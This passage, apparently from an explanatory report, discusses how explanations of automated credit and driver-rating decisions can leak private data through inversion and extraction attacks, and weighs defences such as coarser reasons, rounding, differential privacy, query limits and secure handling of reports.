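The bank could instead release less detail. The attack by Luo and colleagues showed that rounding the Shapley values isn't enough. But if the letter names only the two main reasons, in order, out of 14 features, there are 14 × 13 = 182 possible letters, so the reasons can sort applicants into at most 182 groups. This limit holds however clever the attacker is, although in a small group even a vague reason may expose somebody. Applicants also don't learn how much they would need to change.

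Counterfactual explanations tell applicants what would have changed the decision, but they can also reveal other answers on the application form. Suppose a scorecard adds 0.02 points per £1,000 of income, subtracts 0.05 points per £1,000 of debt and approves anyone with at least 1.1 points. An applicant who earns £70,000 would be approved with debts of up to £6,000. If a thief knows the scorecard and steals a letter stating that £6,000 limit, they can calculate the applicant's income exactly.

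If the bank rounded the figure down to a multiple of £5,000, the letter would give £5,000, and the thief could conclude only that the income was between £67,500 and £80,000. The advice would still be correct, but the applicant might pay off £1,000 more than necessary. Rounding up would hide the income just as well, but an applicant who followed the advice would be turned down again.

Counterfactuals can also be generated with differential privacy. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one study, these counterfactuals were little more useful for copying a model than having none, but kept some of their value as advice. That study tested model extraction, so its results may not apply to inversion.

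### Limiting queries and looking after reports

Query limits apply mainly when the attacker uses the bank's own service. They slow down searching for a face or copying a large model, and they hardly affect ordinary applicants, who rarely apply more than a few times. But the attack by Luo and colleagues needed only 100 queries, which ten accounts could send by making ten each. Oksuz and colleagues note that copying a model from counterfactuals also takes few queries, which can look like normal use. Checking customers' identities before showing them explanations would make extra accounts harder to open, but it would be less convenient. Monitoring can catch longer attacks, but attackers who know how a detector works have often evaded it.

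To guard against leaked reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures: encrypting the reports, giving access only to staff who need them, logging who opens them and deleting them on schedule. They classify these measures as proposals because none of the studies they review tested them against an attack. The measures don't make the explanations less accurate, but they make them less convenient to use, for instance when a bank wants an outside firm to analyse thousands of decisions. The bank could send the firm totals for groups of applicants instead of individual reports.

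A bank that keeps the application form anyway gains little by protecting the explanation more closely than the form, because the form is more useful to a thief. The haulage company, by contrast, deletes each driver's photograph within seconds, so the heatmap may be the only thing left from which somebody could reconstruct the face. The driver needs the heatmap only while they can still dispute the rating. If the company allows 30 days for disputes, it should delete the heatmap on day 31 unless a dispute is still open.
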